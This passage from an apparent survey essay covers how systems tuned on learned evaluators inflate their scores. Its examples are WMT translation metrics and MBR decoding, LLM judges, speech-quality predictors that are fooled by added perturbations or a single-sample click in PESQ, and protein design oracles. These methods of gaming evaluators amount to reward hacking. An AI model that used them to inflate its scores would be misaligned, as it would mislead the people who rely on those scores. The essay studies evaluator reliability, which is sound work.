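| Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 | 0.96 |
| Bhojpuri | 11.5 | 19 | 1.7 | 94.9 | 0.85 |

In Korean, human raters placed Shy-hunyuan-MT in a tie for first with Gemini and the human translators, so the metrics' ranking was right or nearly right. In Icelandic, it was barely ahead of Gemini on AutoRank (1.0 against 1.8), but human raters scored it 14.4 points below Gemini and also below GPT-4.1.

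The score of 3.2 for Egyptian Arabic has a different cause. Kocmi and colleagues note that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, when the task called for the Egyptian dialect. Annotators treated this as failure, and their agreement was almost perfect. Metrics that estimate quality without a reference usually don't take the target language as an input, so they can give high scores to fluent text in the wrong variety. Annotators scored the four systems with the best AutoRanks below 4 out of 100. They gave 77.0 to GPT-4.1, which had a worse AutoRank of 6.7, and 74.0 to Command A, which had 8.6. Because the metrics misjudged a whole group of systems, the result is weak evidence about how Shy-hunyuan-MT in particular was trained.

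### How much of the fall the training reward explains

Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers trained it with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce translations that score highly. The scores came from XCOMET-XXL and from GEMBA with DeepSeek V3 as the judge. AutoRank averaged five metrics, and three were closely related to these training rewards: a smaller version of XCOMET-XXL and two that used GEMBA's prompting method with different judges. A fourth, CometKiwi, belongs to the same family as XCOMET. Only MetricX, with a fifth of the weight, came from a separate line. Averaging offers little protection against inflated scores when four of the five metrics are related to what the system was trained on.

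*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), released before the human results, warned that the automatic ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among their own outputs. The WMT25 organisers included GEMBA in the ranking partly to reduce that bias, but some teams had already used it as a reward.

In the final report, Kocmi and colleagues say only that the discrepancy "may be due to" the training signal, and that caution seems right. Other systems that used metrics also ranked lower with people than on AutoRank. Command A's contest version, which chose its outputs with a metric, was second on AutoRank for Czech to German and eighth with people. In2x, which also chose its outputs with a metric, was second on AutoRank for English to Japanese and between ninth and sixteenth with people. But tuning on metrics evidently doesn't always push a system's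 automatic rank above its human one. Algharb also used metrics to choose its outputs, and people ranked it first for English to Chinese, ahead of several systems with similar or better AutoRanks.

For Maasai, AutoRank used only chrF++, so neither reward was part of the score, yet Shy-hunyuan-MT still ranked first on AutoRank and sixth in the human evaluation. This is weak evidence, because no system reached even 10 points out of 100 and annotator agreement was very low (0.17). Still, it shows that human raters can place AutoRank's top system lower for reasons other than a shared learned metric.

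Some fall was also to be expected by chance, because the leader on any noisy score has probably had some luck and tends to do worse when measured again. But luck should produce different leaders in different language pairs, and Shy-hunyuan-MT led 15 of them, often by a clear margin. For English to Russian, the runner-up was at 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 42. A lead this consistent needs a systematic cause, either real quality or something the metrics overrate, and the human ratings rule out quality as the whole explanation.

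The human ratings are noisy too. Agreement between annotators ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, with Chinese at 0.23. English to Czech and Czech to German had only one annotator each, so nobody could measure agreement there. Each system's average covers roughly 330 to 450 annotations, which evens out much of the disagreement, but the Japanese result is still less certain than the Icelandic one. An MT researcher who re-examined 40 of the Serbian documents found that annotators had missed some nonexistent words and had marked down some passages just for using the Latin alphabet. Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Shy-hunyuan-MT still stayed near the top in the new ratings.

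Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best constrained system, winning that category in 10 language pairs. Training on metrics may well have improved its translations while also inflating its scores. Separating the two effects would require a version of the same model trained without metric-based rewards, which the contest did not include.

### Choosing a translation by minimum Bayes risk

Unbabel's 2024 system used a metric at a later stage, to choose which translation to submit. In this method, called minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, a model first writes several candidate translations of the same sentence. A metric such as COMET, a network trained on human ratings, normally compares a translation with a human reference, but none is available at this point, so MBR uses the other candidates as stand-ins. It scores each candidate against every other one and submits the candidate with the highest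 average score. If the candidates represent the plausible correct translations, the winner is the one expected to score best against the correct one.

Suppose there are three candidates, with made-up scores between 0 and 1:

| Candidate | Scored against A | Scored against B | Scored against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.80 | – | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.70 | – | 0.65 |

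B wins because it is closest to the other two. Suppose that C contains a phrase the metric overrates by 0.15, whatever the reference. C's scores rise to 0.75 and 0.85, its average becomes 0.80, and the system submits C. When the same metric later scores C against a human reference, that score also includes the undeserved 0.15.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding selects for evaluator bias as well as quality. A larger pool of candidates is more likely to include translations the metric overrates, but also more likely to include good ones. People have generally rated translations chosen this way with a neural metric above those from ordinary decoding, so the gain in the metric is partly real improvement and partly inflation.

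### What one metric's gain does to the others

Pombal and colleagues measured the mixture by decoding the same model in different ways. They used Tower-v2-7B, a smaller relative of the 2024 entry, on the WMT test set from 2023. The baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next word at every step. For MBR, they drew 20 candidates per passage and chose among them with one of four metrics. These are results for English to Chinese, where higher is better in every column:

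| Decoding method | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 38.91 | 39.14 |
| MBR with chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 43.45 | 43.97 |

Choosing translations with COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points and lowered chrF, which counts shared runs of characters, by 3.48. BLEURT, another network trained on human ratings, fell slightly. Choosing with BLEURT raised BLEURT and lowered COMET. Each method therefore looks best on the metric used to choose. By the estimates of an earlier study of how metric differences relate to human preferences, a COMET gain of more than one point implies that people would prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues think that figure is probably too high here, because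 the study assumed nobody had tuned the systems on COMET.

The fall in chrF doesn't by itself show that the translations got worse. Like BLEU, chrF gives little credit for rewording, and MBR with a neural metric may produce more rewording. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that fixed formulas may be biased against these systems. They studied English to Chinese closely because the effects were strongest there. In the other three language pairs they tested, the neural metrics agreed on which decoding method was better, though the fixed formulas still disagreed with them.

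In about 63% of individual passages, COMET and chrF still moved in the same direction after MBR with COMET. The disagreement came from the roughly one-third in which COMET rose and chrF fell. Passages with no change in chrF gained almost two COMET points on average. For comparison, the same analysis was run on an improvement unrelated to the metrics, replacing the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one. COMET and chrF then agreed on more than 70% of passages, without the same shift towards COMET.

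Pombal and colleagues found a similar distortion when they compared COMET with human ratings instead of chrF. They used the 2024 contest's English-to-Chinese ratings to compare Tower and GPT-4, each against the same four other systems. The relation between gaps in COMET scores and gaps in human ratings was distorted for Tower, which had used COMET for MBR, relative to GPT-4. This is better evidence of inflation than the disagreement with chrF, because rewording alone should not lower a human rating.

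Developers who know about the problem often tune on one metric and report another. The results suggest that this helps little when the two metrics are related. MBR with BLEURT also distorted the relation between COMET and chrF, though less than MBR with COMET did. Most neural metrics were trained on similar human ratings with similar networks, so they probably overrate some of the same things. Unbabel's 2024 result fits this explanation. The company chose translations with COMET, and its system still came first everywhere in that year's AutoRank, which used MetricX and CometKiwi.

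Language-model judges were just as vulnerable to score inflation. Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus 2, an open model trained for grading, as the metric for MBR decoding in Chinese-to-English translation. The Prometheus 2 score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99.

Interference was weaker when a metric only selected the training data. Pombal and colleagues used each of three metrics (MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi) to select 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million, and trained a small Gemma model on each selection. Nearly every metric, including fixed formulas, scored these models above one trained on a random sample, so much of the gain was probably real. But each of the three metrics gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection, so the scores could not establish which metric was the best filter.

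### Choosing with several metrics at once

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) used human ratings to confirm that neural metrics overestimate the quality of MBR translations, whether those translations were selected with the same metric or a different neural one. They then selected translations with an ensemble of metrics, and these did better in their human evaluation than translations selected with a single metric.

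Averaging several metrics can help if their blind spots differ. If one of five equally weighted metrics overrates a phrase by 0.15, the average rises by only 0.03, which may not be enough to beat a better candidate, but if all five overrate it by that much, the average rises by the full 0.15. An ensemble also leaves fewer metrics for independent evaluation, just as training an image generator on several feature networks leaves fewer networks to test it with. A team that has decoded with every leading neural metric therefore needs human ratings even more than a team that used only COMET.

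### Estimating what the metric would have said

Pombal and colleagues also tried to repair the compromised metric. Their method, MintAdjust, learns how COMET normally relates to other metrics and uses that relation to replace COMET's scores.

MintAdjust trains a random forest (an average of many small decision trees) to predict a passage's COMET score from its chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX scores. The training data are translations that were not chosen with a metric, which in the main experiment are Tower's greedy translations. MintAdjust then applies the forest to the translations under evaluation. If passages with a certain combination of other scores normally get about 85 from COMET, and an MBR translation with the same combination gets 88, MintAdjust scores it at about 85. The method requires no human ratings.

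Pombal and colleagues tested the method on the 2024 contest, using every comparison between Tower and another system across 11 language pairs. They measured success by soft pairwise accuracy, which compares the statistical confidence of the human ranking with that of the metric. If the human ratings give a p-value of 0.05 for a pair of systems and the metric gives 0.40, the metric scores 1 − |0.05 − 0.40| = 0.65 on that pair. The second column below covers only comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

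| Score | All comparisons with Tower | Strong rivals only |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, unadjusted | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| XCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| AutoRank | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

MintAdjust came first in both columns, but it beat the unadjusted COMET score by only 0.0001 across all comparisons and by 0.007 against strong rivals, where a ranking is hardest to get right. Neither gain seems large enough to solve the problem. The more useful finding may be that XCOMET, MetricX and AutoRank did no better than COMET, the metric Tower had been tuned on, so changing to another neural metric would not have helped the contest.

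Other versions did better. One that used only reference-based metrics as inputs, and learned from all the other systems in the contest, reached 0.8656. However, Pombal and colleagues tried 18 combinations of inputs and training systems on the same data, so the best score is probably inflated, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favors those that were high by chance.

Using the method also requires knowing which metric caused the interference. Teams don't always disclose this, and Shy-hunyuan-MT was trained on two evaluators at once. MintAdjust's inputs are also biased, because MBR with COMET inflates the related metrics used to predict COMET. Pombal and colleagues hope that a varied set of inputs dilutes this bias. With only reference-free metrics, accuracy fell back to 0.8199. The test covered one interfering metric and one tuned system, so it remains unclear how well the method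 handles a model trained on a metric rather than decoded with one.

### The 2026 ratings

For 2026, WMT changed its procedure and planned to have people rate every submitted system except obvious failures, instead of using automatic scores to choose which systems they rated. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analysed the released data for 16 language pairs and found that human translators came first in the resulting ratings. The lower rankings depended on how the ratings were averaged. Machine translations that people had corrected ranked eighth when every passage counted equally and second when every document did.

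Kanojia and colleagues had also entered the contest, and their entry was in effect a large experiment in using metrics to choose translations. Ten of the 16 language pairs had no human reference, so they built substitutes. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, translated 3,277 documents under various prompts. The team scored the candidates with three metrics that don't need a reference, then used a selection rule to keep one per document.

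Kanojia and colleagues first selected documents by combining the rankings from MetricX and CometKiwi. A language detector flagged 154 of the selected documents as in the wrong language, though nine were false alarms in which it confused Indonesian with Malay. Of 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. The 2025 organisers had suspected that metrics would miss this kind of error in Egyptian Arabic, and here selecting by metric rankings favoured it. Kanojia and colleagues then added a penalty for the wrong language, which removed all the flagged documents, and relied mainly on MetricX.

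People then rated the chosen translations along with the other entries. When the rule chose a candidate from GPT-5.5 or Gemini, the translation scored about 1.4 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro's own contest entry on the same passages. When it chose one from the smaller open models, most of them specialised for translation, the gap was 17.3 points. Gemini's entry scored about the same on both sets of passages, so the second set wasn't harder, and the rule had rejected better translations. Kanojia and colleagues estimate that always choosing GPT-5.5 or Gemini candidates would have raised the overall average from 75.9 to about 81.3.

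Developers may have tuned some of the candidate models on the same families of metrics used for selection, which would make this another case of metric interference. Missing information may also explain part of the loss. The loss was worst on spoken documents, where annotators could watch the original video but the metrics received only an automatic transcript.

A reference can introduce the same kind of bias even when the metric is a fixed formula. Kanojia and colleagues scored the contest systems with chrF against their substitute references, 23% of which came from GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had the highest chrF of any system, but people ranked it eighth. Across all the systems, the substitutes still worked about as well as human references. On the passages that had both, the two chrF rankings had rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.82 with the human ranking. XCOMET in 2023 also had a good overall correlation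 despite a large error for one system.

The older learned metrics did poorly in WMT's 2026 comparison of evaluators. *Hy-MT3* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team, reports each evaluator's score as an average of its agreement with people on individual passages and on whole systems. chrF scored 0.746, ahead of COMET at 0.736, the largest XCOMET at 0.681 and CometKiwi at 0.575, while the best language-model judges reached about 0.83. Years of tuning translation systems on COMET-family metrics could explain the older learned metrics' low scores, but so could longer documents or output in the wrong language, and the averages don't distinguish between these causes.

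Developers are also already using judges to build translation systems. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates a pool of candidate translations, has language models compare them in pairs, and submits the one with the most votes. Kanojia and colleagues list this University of Amsterdam entry among the six strongest in the human ratings, so a system that selects translations with a judge can still produce good ones. But because judges had already selected the translations, an automatic ranking by similar judges would not have been an independent measure of their quality.

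Tencent's team now uses the average of grades from two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model, as its main metric. On its general translation tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with reasoning enabled ranks first with 94.1, and the runner-up scores 92.1. The same translations rank fourth on a second score, from a judge built on OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The change in rank may not be favouritism, because the two scores also use different grading instructions, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was grading its own output in the first one.

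## Speech recordings altered to raise their predicted quality

The translation contests could not show how much of a tuned system's score was inflation, because nobody entered the same system without the tuning. Ochiai, Delcroix and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison with speech in *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality*. They slightly altered recordings that seven systems had already cleaned up, so that trained predictors would score them higher, and had listeners compare some of the altered versions with the unaltered ones. One predictor's scores rose by as much as two points on a five-point scale, but listeners rated the altered recordings no better.

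### Listening tests and the networks that predict them

Speech enhancement removes noise, echo and other damage from a recording. The usual measure of success is the mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). Some tests ask for separate ratings of the speech, the background noise and the overall quality.

These tests take a lot of work. In *Objective and subjective evaluation of speech enhancement methods in the UDASE task*, Leglaive, Fraticelli and colleagues (2024) had 32 people rate 128 recordings, each in five versions, for a 2023 contest. Each listener gave 480 ratings over about 80 minutes, but each version of a recording got only eight ratings per question. Ratings of single recordings are also noisy. Reddy, Gopal and Cutler (2020) found in *DNSMOS* that ratings from two crowdsourced tests of the same clips had a correlation of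 only about 0.5. Averaging the ratings over all of a system's clips raised the correlation above 0.9.

DNSMOS is a neural network that predicts the MOS from the audio alone. Older formulas compare the processed recording with a clean copy of the same speech, which doesn't exist for a recording made in a noisy room. *DNSMOS P.835* (Reddy, Gopal and Cutler, 2021) describes a later version built with about 30,000 rated clips (75 hours of audio), including the output of about 40 noise-suppression models. On new clips from 17 Microsoft systems, that version's average overall score for each system correlated at 0.98 with listeners' ratings.

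Agreement can be much worse on unfamiliar sounds. When Leglaive and colleagues gave DNSMOS pure white noise, it predicted an overall quality of 2.22, compared with 2.91 for clean speech. They suggest that white noise was too unlike the training data. Close, Hain and Goetze (2024) trained their entry in that contest to raise DNSMOS. They report in *Hallucination in Perceptual Metric-Driven Speech Enhancement Networks* that it had the highest DNSMOS score but came last in the listening test.

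*Lessons Learned from the URGENT 2024 Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Zhang, Saijo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar mismatch. One entry ranked first on DNSMOS and second on another predictor, NISQA, but 18th with listeners. The paper doesn't say whether the entry's developers had tuned it on either predictor. Two newer predictors, UTMOS and SCOREQ, agreed with listeners better than the other automatic measures compared.

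### Adjusting the recording itself

Ochiai and colleagues used all four of these predictors, which also formed part of the automatic ranking in the 2026 URGENT challenge. They worked with 1,023 test recordings as processed by the challenge's six finalists and a baseline system. To each processed recording they added a faint signal, z, chosen to make this quantity as small as possible:

(1 − λ) × distance from the original − λ × average of the four predicted scores

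The first term keeps the altered recording close to the original, and the second raises its predicted quality. The weight λ balances them, and the study used values of 0.005 and 0.05.

Because the predictors are neural networks, a program can calculate how a small change to any point in the waveform would affect their scores. The procedure starts with very quiet random noise and adjusts z in 500 small steps, each in the direction that reduces the quantity above. The enhancement system and the predictors don't change, and the procedure never uses a clean copy of the speech.

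The four predictors differ in design and training data, so it was reasonable to hope that only a real improvement in the recordings would raise all their scores at once.

### The scores that rose and the scores that did not

The table gives the range across the seven systems. Distill-MOS is a fifth predictor that Ochiai and colleagues left out of the optimisation, and PESQ is a fixed formula that compares a recording with clean speech.

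| Measure | Original scores | Change at λ = 0.005 | Change at λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNSMOS | 2.90 to 3.06 | +0.24 to +0.52 | +0.50 to +0.75 |
| NISQA | 2.98 to 3.38 | +1.04 to +1.31 | +1.67 to +2.06 |
| UTMOS | 2.21 to 2.77 | +0.13 to +0.21 | +0.47 to +0.69 |
| SCOREQ | 2.96 to 3.67 | +0.12 to +0.20 | +0.28 to +0.46 |
| Distill-MOS (left out) | 3.12 to 3.68 | −0.01 to +0.03 | −0.02 to +0.02 |
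| PESQ | 2.47 to 2.81 | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.17 to −0.05 |

All four optimised scores rose for every system. Even at the lower setting, the smallest gain on NISQA was more than twice the original gap between the best and worst of the seven systems.

PESQ is one of eight challenge metrics that use the clean speech or known facts about it, such as the words or the speaker. At the lower setting, scores on seven of the eight changed by no more than 0.01. The eighth, the percentage of characters that a speech recogniser transcribed correctly, changed by between −0.66 and +0.17 points. At the higher setting, scores on several of the eight got slightly worse.

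Distill-MOS scores also barely changed, although the predictor does distinguish between systems. On the original recordings, it scored the baseline lowest and the leaderboard's top system highest. A held-out predictor like this is an easy way to test whether a gain is real. If it distinguishes ordinary systems but its score doesn't rise with the gain, the gain is probably specific to the predictors used in tuning. A rise would be weaker evidence of real improvement, because related predictors can share blind spots, as the translation metrics did.

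### What listeners heard

Listeners had to judge whether the recordings sounded better, so Ochiai and colleagues used a MUSHRA test, in which people hear all versions of a recording side by side and rate each from 0 to 100. The versions include an unlabelled copy of the clean speech and the unprocessed noisy recording, to check that listeners are paying attention. Twelve people who work on speech processing rated ten English recordings. The analysis excluded one listener, who had rated the unlabelled clean copy below 90 on half the recordings.

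The test covered two finalists, listed under their leaderboard names, baird and RICK2000. The last column gives the largest change, in either direction, that is consistent with the data at the 5% level.

| Comparison | Mean difference | 95% interval | Largest plausible difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RICK2000 minus baird, both unaltered | +8.48 | +2.5 to +14.5 | 13.4 |
| baird, altered at 0.005 minus original | −0.22 | −2.2 to +1.7 | 1.8 |
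| baird, altered at 0.05 minus original | −1.20 | −5.0 to +2.6 | 4.3 |
| RICK2000, altered at 0.005 minus original | −0.65 | −2.6 to +1.3 | 2.2 |

The first row shows that the test could detect a difference between two real systems. None of the alterations raised the average rating, and all three intervals include zero. For baird at the lower setting, the four predicted scores rose by an average of 0.52, or 13% of the 1-to-5 range. The most favourable end of the listeners' interval is less than 2% of their range. The scales aren't strictly comparable, but the mismatch is large.

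The two versions of each recording came from the same system and the same noisy input and differed only in the added signal, so a better system can't explain the higher scores. The listening test found no benefit from the added signal. In the earlier formula, the true gap between the versions is therefore close to zero, and nearly all of the gap in scores is differential bias.

The listening test was small, though, and covered only one language and two of the seven systems. Its intervals reflect how much the 11 listeners differed from one another, not how much the result might change with ten other recordings. Listening tests can also disagree with each other. This test's ranking of the original recordings reversed that of listeners in the challenge itself, who had placed baird first among the finalists and RICK2000 last. Ochiai and colleagues draw no conclusion from this because the recordings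 and the type of test were different.

### Why averaging four predictors didn't help

*ICASSP 2026 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which six finalists are selected using automatic metrics and then ranked by listeners. The automatic ranking averages four groups of metrics, and the four predictors make up one of those groups. Ochiai and colleagues recalculated this ranking on the public test set, altering one system at a time and leaving the other 23 entries unchanged. The baseline rose from 13th to 7th at the lower setting. At the higher setting it rose to 6th, which would have put it in the listening test in place of another team. RICK2000 rose from 6th to 3rd at the lower setting but only to 4th at the higher one.

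Using several predictors did protect the ranking against a cruder attempt, in which Ochiai and colleagues altered the baseline's recordings to raise DNSMOS alone. At the higher setting, DNSMOS rose by 0.88, but the other three predictors' scores fell and the baseline dropped from 13th to 15th.

Averaging several predictors no longer gives that protection when the optimisation includes all of them. A ten-second recording at 48 kHz has 480,000 points, and the procedure can adjust every one to raise four predicted scores. It can combine small changes that suit each predictor, so it doesn't need to find a flaw that they all share. Choosing a translation with several metrics is more constrained, because the choice is limited to a short list of finished candidates, and there may be none that exploits every metric's weaknesses. Averaging is therefore a better safeguard against accidental bias than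 against deliberate tuning, and this probably applies to panels of language-model judges as well.

Ochiai and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with the predictor they optimised it for. They also want contests to keep their ranking predictors secret and base final decisions on listening tests.

### A contest decided by predicted scores

In URGENT, altering recordings could get a team into the final but couldn't win it the contest. The 2026 REAL-TSE challenge, in which systems extract one person's voice from a recorded conversation, used automatic metrics for the final ranking. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *SLT 2026 REAL-TSE Challenge*, noticed that some entries had unusually high DNSMOS overall scores that didn't match how they sounded. They had listeners rate the top five entries. In the track that let systems process whole recordings at once, the listeners' ratings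 had a correlation of 0.18 with the DNSMOS overall score, compared with 0.47 for the original version of DNSMOS. The organisers switched the official ranking to the original version. They also disqualified an entry because the team had added small perturbations to its recordings to inflate their scores.

Klement, Masuyama and colleagues (2026) became suspicious because several teams had DNSMOS scores above 3.5, while clean speech from a standard dataset scores only about 3.2. In *Technical Report for MERL's Real-TSE Challenge Submission*, they altered their own system's output to show how easily scores can be inflated, raising its DNSMOS score from 2.83 to 4.18. Its score on the original version of DNSMOS was 3.33 both before and after the alteration. Even a predictor closely related to the one being optimised can therefore serve as a held-out test when the alteration is this specific to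 one network.

Klement and colleagues had also trained their entry partly on DNSMOS and on a measure of how closely the extracted voice matches the target speaker's. They trained a second version without either. The DNSMOS score hardly changed, but the voice-matching score fell from 0.55 to 0.47. They listened informally to a few examples and couldn't hear any significant difference in the speaker's identity.

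### The same problem with a fixed formula

Speech researchers had already seen optimisation spoil a score that was not learned. PESQ, standardised in 2001, compares a recording with clean speech using a fixed model of hearing. In *The PESQetarian*, de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024) trained a network to maximise PESQ. The network reached 3.82 on a standard test set, compared with 2.78 for the same network trained to match the clean waveform and 1.97 for the unprocessed noisy recordings. But it had added high-pitched artefacts, and when ten audio experts rated ten samples, its output came last, below even the noisy recordings. DNSMOS, a learned predictor that was not used in the training, also scored the output below the noisy recordings.

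Another version of the network, trained to raise PESQ while distorting the speech as much as possible, put a loud click at the start of each recording. De Oliveira and colleagues reproduced the effect by hand. Replacing only the first point of each noisy waveform with 666 raised the average PESQ from 1.97 to 3.46, enough for fourth place on a public leaderboard at the time. They traced the flaw to the step that matches the loudness of the two recordings. The click distorts the loudness estimate, so PESQ underestimates the noise. A later step multiplies the click by zero. Changing how an adapted version of PESQ estimates loudness made it almost immune to the click.

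Any score can fail this way if optimisation finds errors that the score doesn't penalise. The damage can be just as audible with a learned predictor. Close and colleagues trained one network solely to raise the score of a quality predictor they had built, and the network produced meaningless sound. The predictor gave this sound 0.88 out of 1 and clean speech 0.67. The URGENT recordings still sounded normal because the distance term kept them close to the originals.

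Optimising PESQ for a particular recording requires a clean reference copy, which contestants don't have for a hidden test set. DNSMOS needs only the recording, so a team can optimise the files it is about to submit. Learned metrics that need a reference, such as COMET, don't allow this.

De Oliveira and colleagues could find the click's effect in PESQ's code and correct it, but DNSMOS's score of 2.22 for white noise can't be traced to a single line of code. Researchers usually have to search for a learned evaluator's errors by experiment. In *Attacking UTMOS*, Huang and Toda (2026) degraded 30 clear recordings while holding their UTMOS scores steady. Some still scored highly even though PESQ measurements and the researchers' own listening showed bad damage. Huang and Toda don't reject UTMOS as a measure for systems developed without it, but they advise caution when developers have tuned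 a system on it, even indirectly.

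## Designed proteins and molecules scored by a predictor instead of a laboratory

To test a designed protein, a laboratory has to order the DNA, get cells to make the protein and measure what it does. *Generative machine learning for protein design* (Wanasekara, Wagle and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 generative methods for proteins alone, and testing designs from all of them this way would be slow and expensive. Researchers therefore often compare design methods using a trained model's predictions, which tend to be least reliable for the unfamiliar sequences that designers most want to score.

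### Oracles for biological sequences

A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acid, and a strand of DNA is a chain built from four kinds of base. A sequence designer usually starts from sequences that a laboratory has already measured, for example for how brightly each protein glows, and looks for a new one that would do better. The designer scores new sequences with a model fitted to those measurements. Researchers call this model an oracle, but it is a learned evaluator and can be wrong.

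New designs are often out of distribution for the oracle because the measured sequences are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. One common dataset, UTR, has 280,000 DNA sequences of 50 bases each, with a measurement of how heavily ribosomes (the cell's protein-making machinery) load onto each one. There are 4⁵⁰ possible sequences of that length, so the dataset covers about one in 4.5 trillion trillion. Another dataset has 51,715 versions of green fluorescent protein (GFP), which is 237 amino acids long, and none has more than 15 mutations from the natural protein.

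Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) report in *Overconfident Oracles* that a standard UTR oracle gave scores of 0.78 and 0.86 to sequences made entirely of adenine or entirely of thymine, although the highest score in the data was 0.73. They also trained a similar oracle on 1% of a dataset in which a laboratory had measured every possible DNA sequence of eight bases, so they could check its predictions on the other 99%. The errors were large at both ends of the scale, including among the best sequences, which are the ones designers want.

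### Rankings that changed with the oracle's random seed

Surana and colleagues then compared 12 design methods on the UTR and GFP tasks. They ran each method eight times with different random seeds and drew 128 sequences per run. They ranked the methods by the best oracle score from each run, averaged over the eight runs.

Next they retrained the oracle five times, changing only its seed. On GFP, three different methods came first, depending on the seed. On the UTR task, BootGen came first every time, but CMA-ES was second under one oracle and eighth under another. Published comparisons can differ in the same way, because the popular package Design-Bench supplies code for training its oracles but not the trained oracles, and the code doesn't fix the seed.

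Oracles with different architectures disagreed even more. The table gives the GFP ranks of five of the 12 methods.

| Design method | Design-Bench oracle, five seeds | TAPE oracle | ESM-1b oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| BootGen | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 3 |
| MINs | 3, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 8 |
| CbAS | 5, 1, 3, 5, 5 | 3 | 5 |
| GFN-AL | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 1 |
| BO-qEI | 12, 12, 11, 12, 12 | 12 | 2 |

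These oracles differ in training data as well as architecture. The Design-Bench oracle was trained on a random 90% of the data, while TAPE and ESM-1b were trained only on proteins with up to three mutations. But GFN-AL ranked tenth under TAPE and first under ESM-1b, even though those two had the same training split.

All three GFP oracles also did badly when Surana and colleagues compared their predictions with measured brightness. TAPE was fairly accurate on its training sequences but not on sequences with more mutations, and the other two were inaccurate even on their training sequences. Measured brightness falls into a dim cluster and a bright one, and Surana and colleagues suspect that the oracles mostly just assign each sequence to one or the other.

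The random seed used in training affects which errors an oracle learns, but those errors are fixed once training ends, so they are evaluator bias for anyone who uses only that oracle. Taking the best of 128 scores makes the problem worse, as choosing translations with a metric did. Averaging the scores of several retrained oracles would not remove errors they share, and BootGen's perfect record on the UTR task may be an example of such errors.

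### Checks that don't need a trained model

Surana and colleagues propose screening designs with simple biophysical measures before trusting an oracle's score. For DNA, they check the share of each base, the combined share of guanine and cytosine, and the length of single-base runs. For proteins, they check molecular weight, the share of aromatic amino acids, the pH at which the protein has no net charge, how strongly it repels water, and an instability index. A sequence passes if every value lies within the middle 99% of values in a reference dataset.

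With the UTR dataset as the reference, fewer than 30% of BootGen's UTR sequences passed, while five methods that the oracles had ranked below it had pass rates above 90%. On GFP, ESM-1b's two top-ranked methods were GFN-AL and BO-qEI, but only 5.5% of GFN-AL's designs passed and none of BO-qEI's did.

A sequence may pass and still not work, or fail only because it is unusual. Pass rates also depend on the reference. The six methods that did best against the UTR dataset did much worse against a collection of natural human sequences. Surana and colleagues had no laboratory results for the new designs, so they could show that the oracles' rankings conflict but not which ranking is right.

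### Folding the design back into shape

To design a protein with a particular shape, designers commonly use one model to generate a backbone, the path of the chain through space, and a second model to pick amino acids that should fold into it. A structure predictor such as AlphaFold2 or ESMFold then predicts a shape from the finished sequence. The design passes if the prediction is confident and close to the intended shape. *Limitations of the refolding pipeline for de novo protein design* (Korbeld, Viliuga and Fürst, 2026) describes this as the field's standard check.

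The confidence score, pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) explains that it reflects AlphaFold's confidence in the local structure around each amino acid. The measure of closeness is the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), a typical distance between matching atoms after a program has laid one shape over the other. Korbeld and colleagues found no standard cut-offs. Studies commonly require an RMSD below 1.5 or 2 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), but their pLDDT thresholds range from 70 to 90, so two papers' success rates may not be comparable.

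### How well confidence predicts laboratory success

*Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success* (Garcia, Dixit and Rocklin, 2026) collected 614 designs that laboratories had tested in 11 earlier studies. A design counted as a success if bacteria produced it and it dissolved, stayed a single unit instead of clumping, and had the intended mix of helices and sheets. The designers had used Rosetta, a program based on physical energies, and none of the predictors under test, so metric interference can't have inflated the confidence scores.

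The scores separated successes from failures only moderately. After Garcia and colleagues removed 44 designs with solved structures, the scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.72 in AUROC, the measure used earlier to compare image-scoring methods, where 0.50 is chance. ESMFold's pLDDT did best and AlphaFold3's did worst. Combining all the scores in one statistical model did not significantly improve the result.

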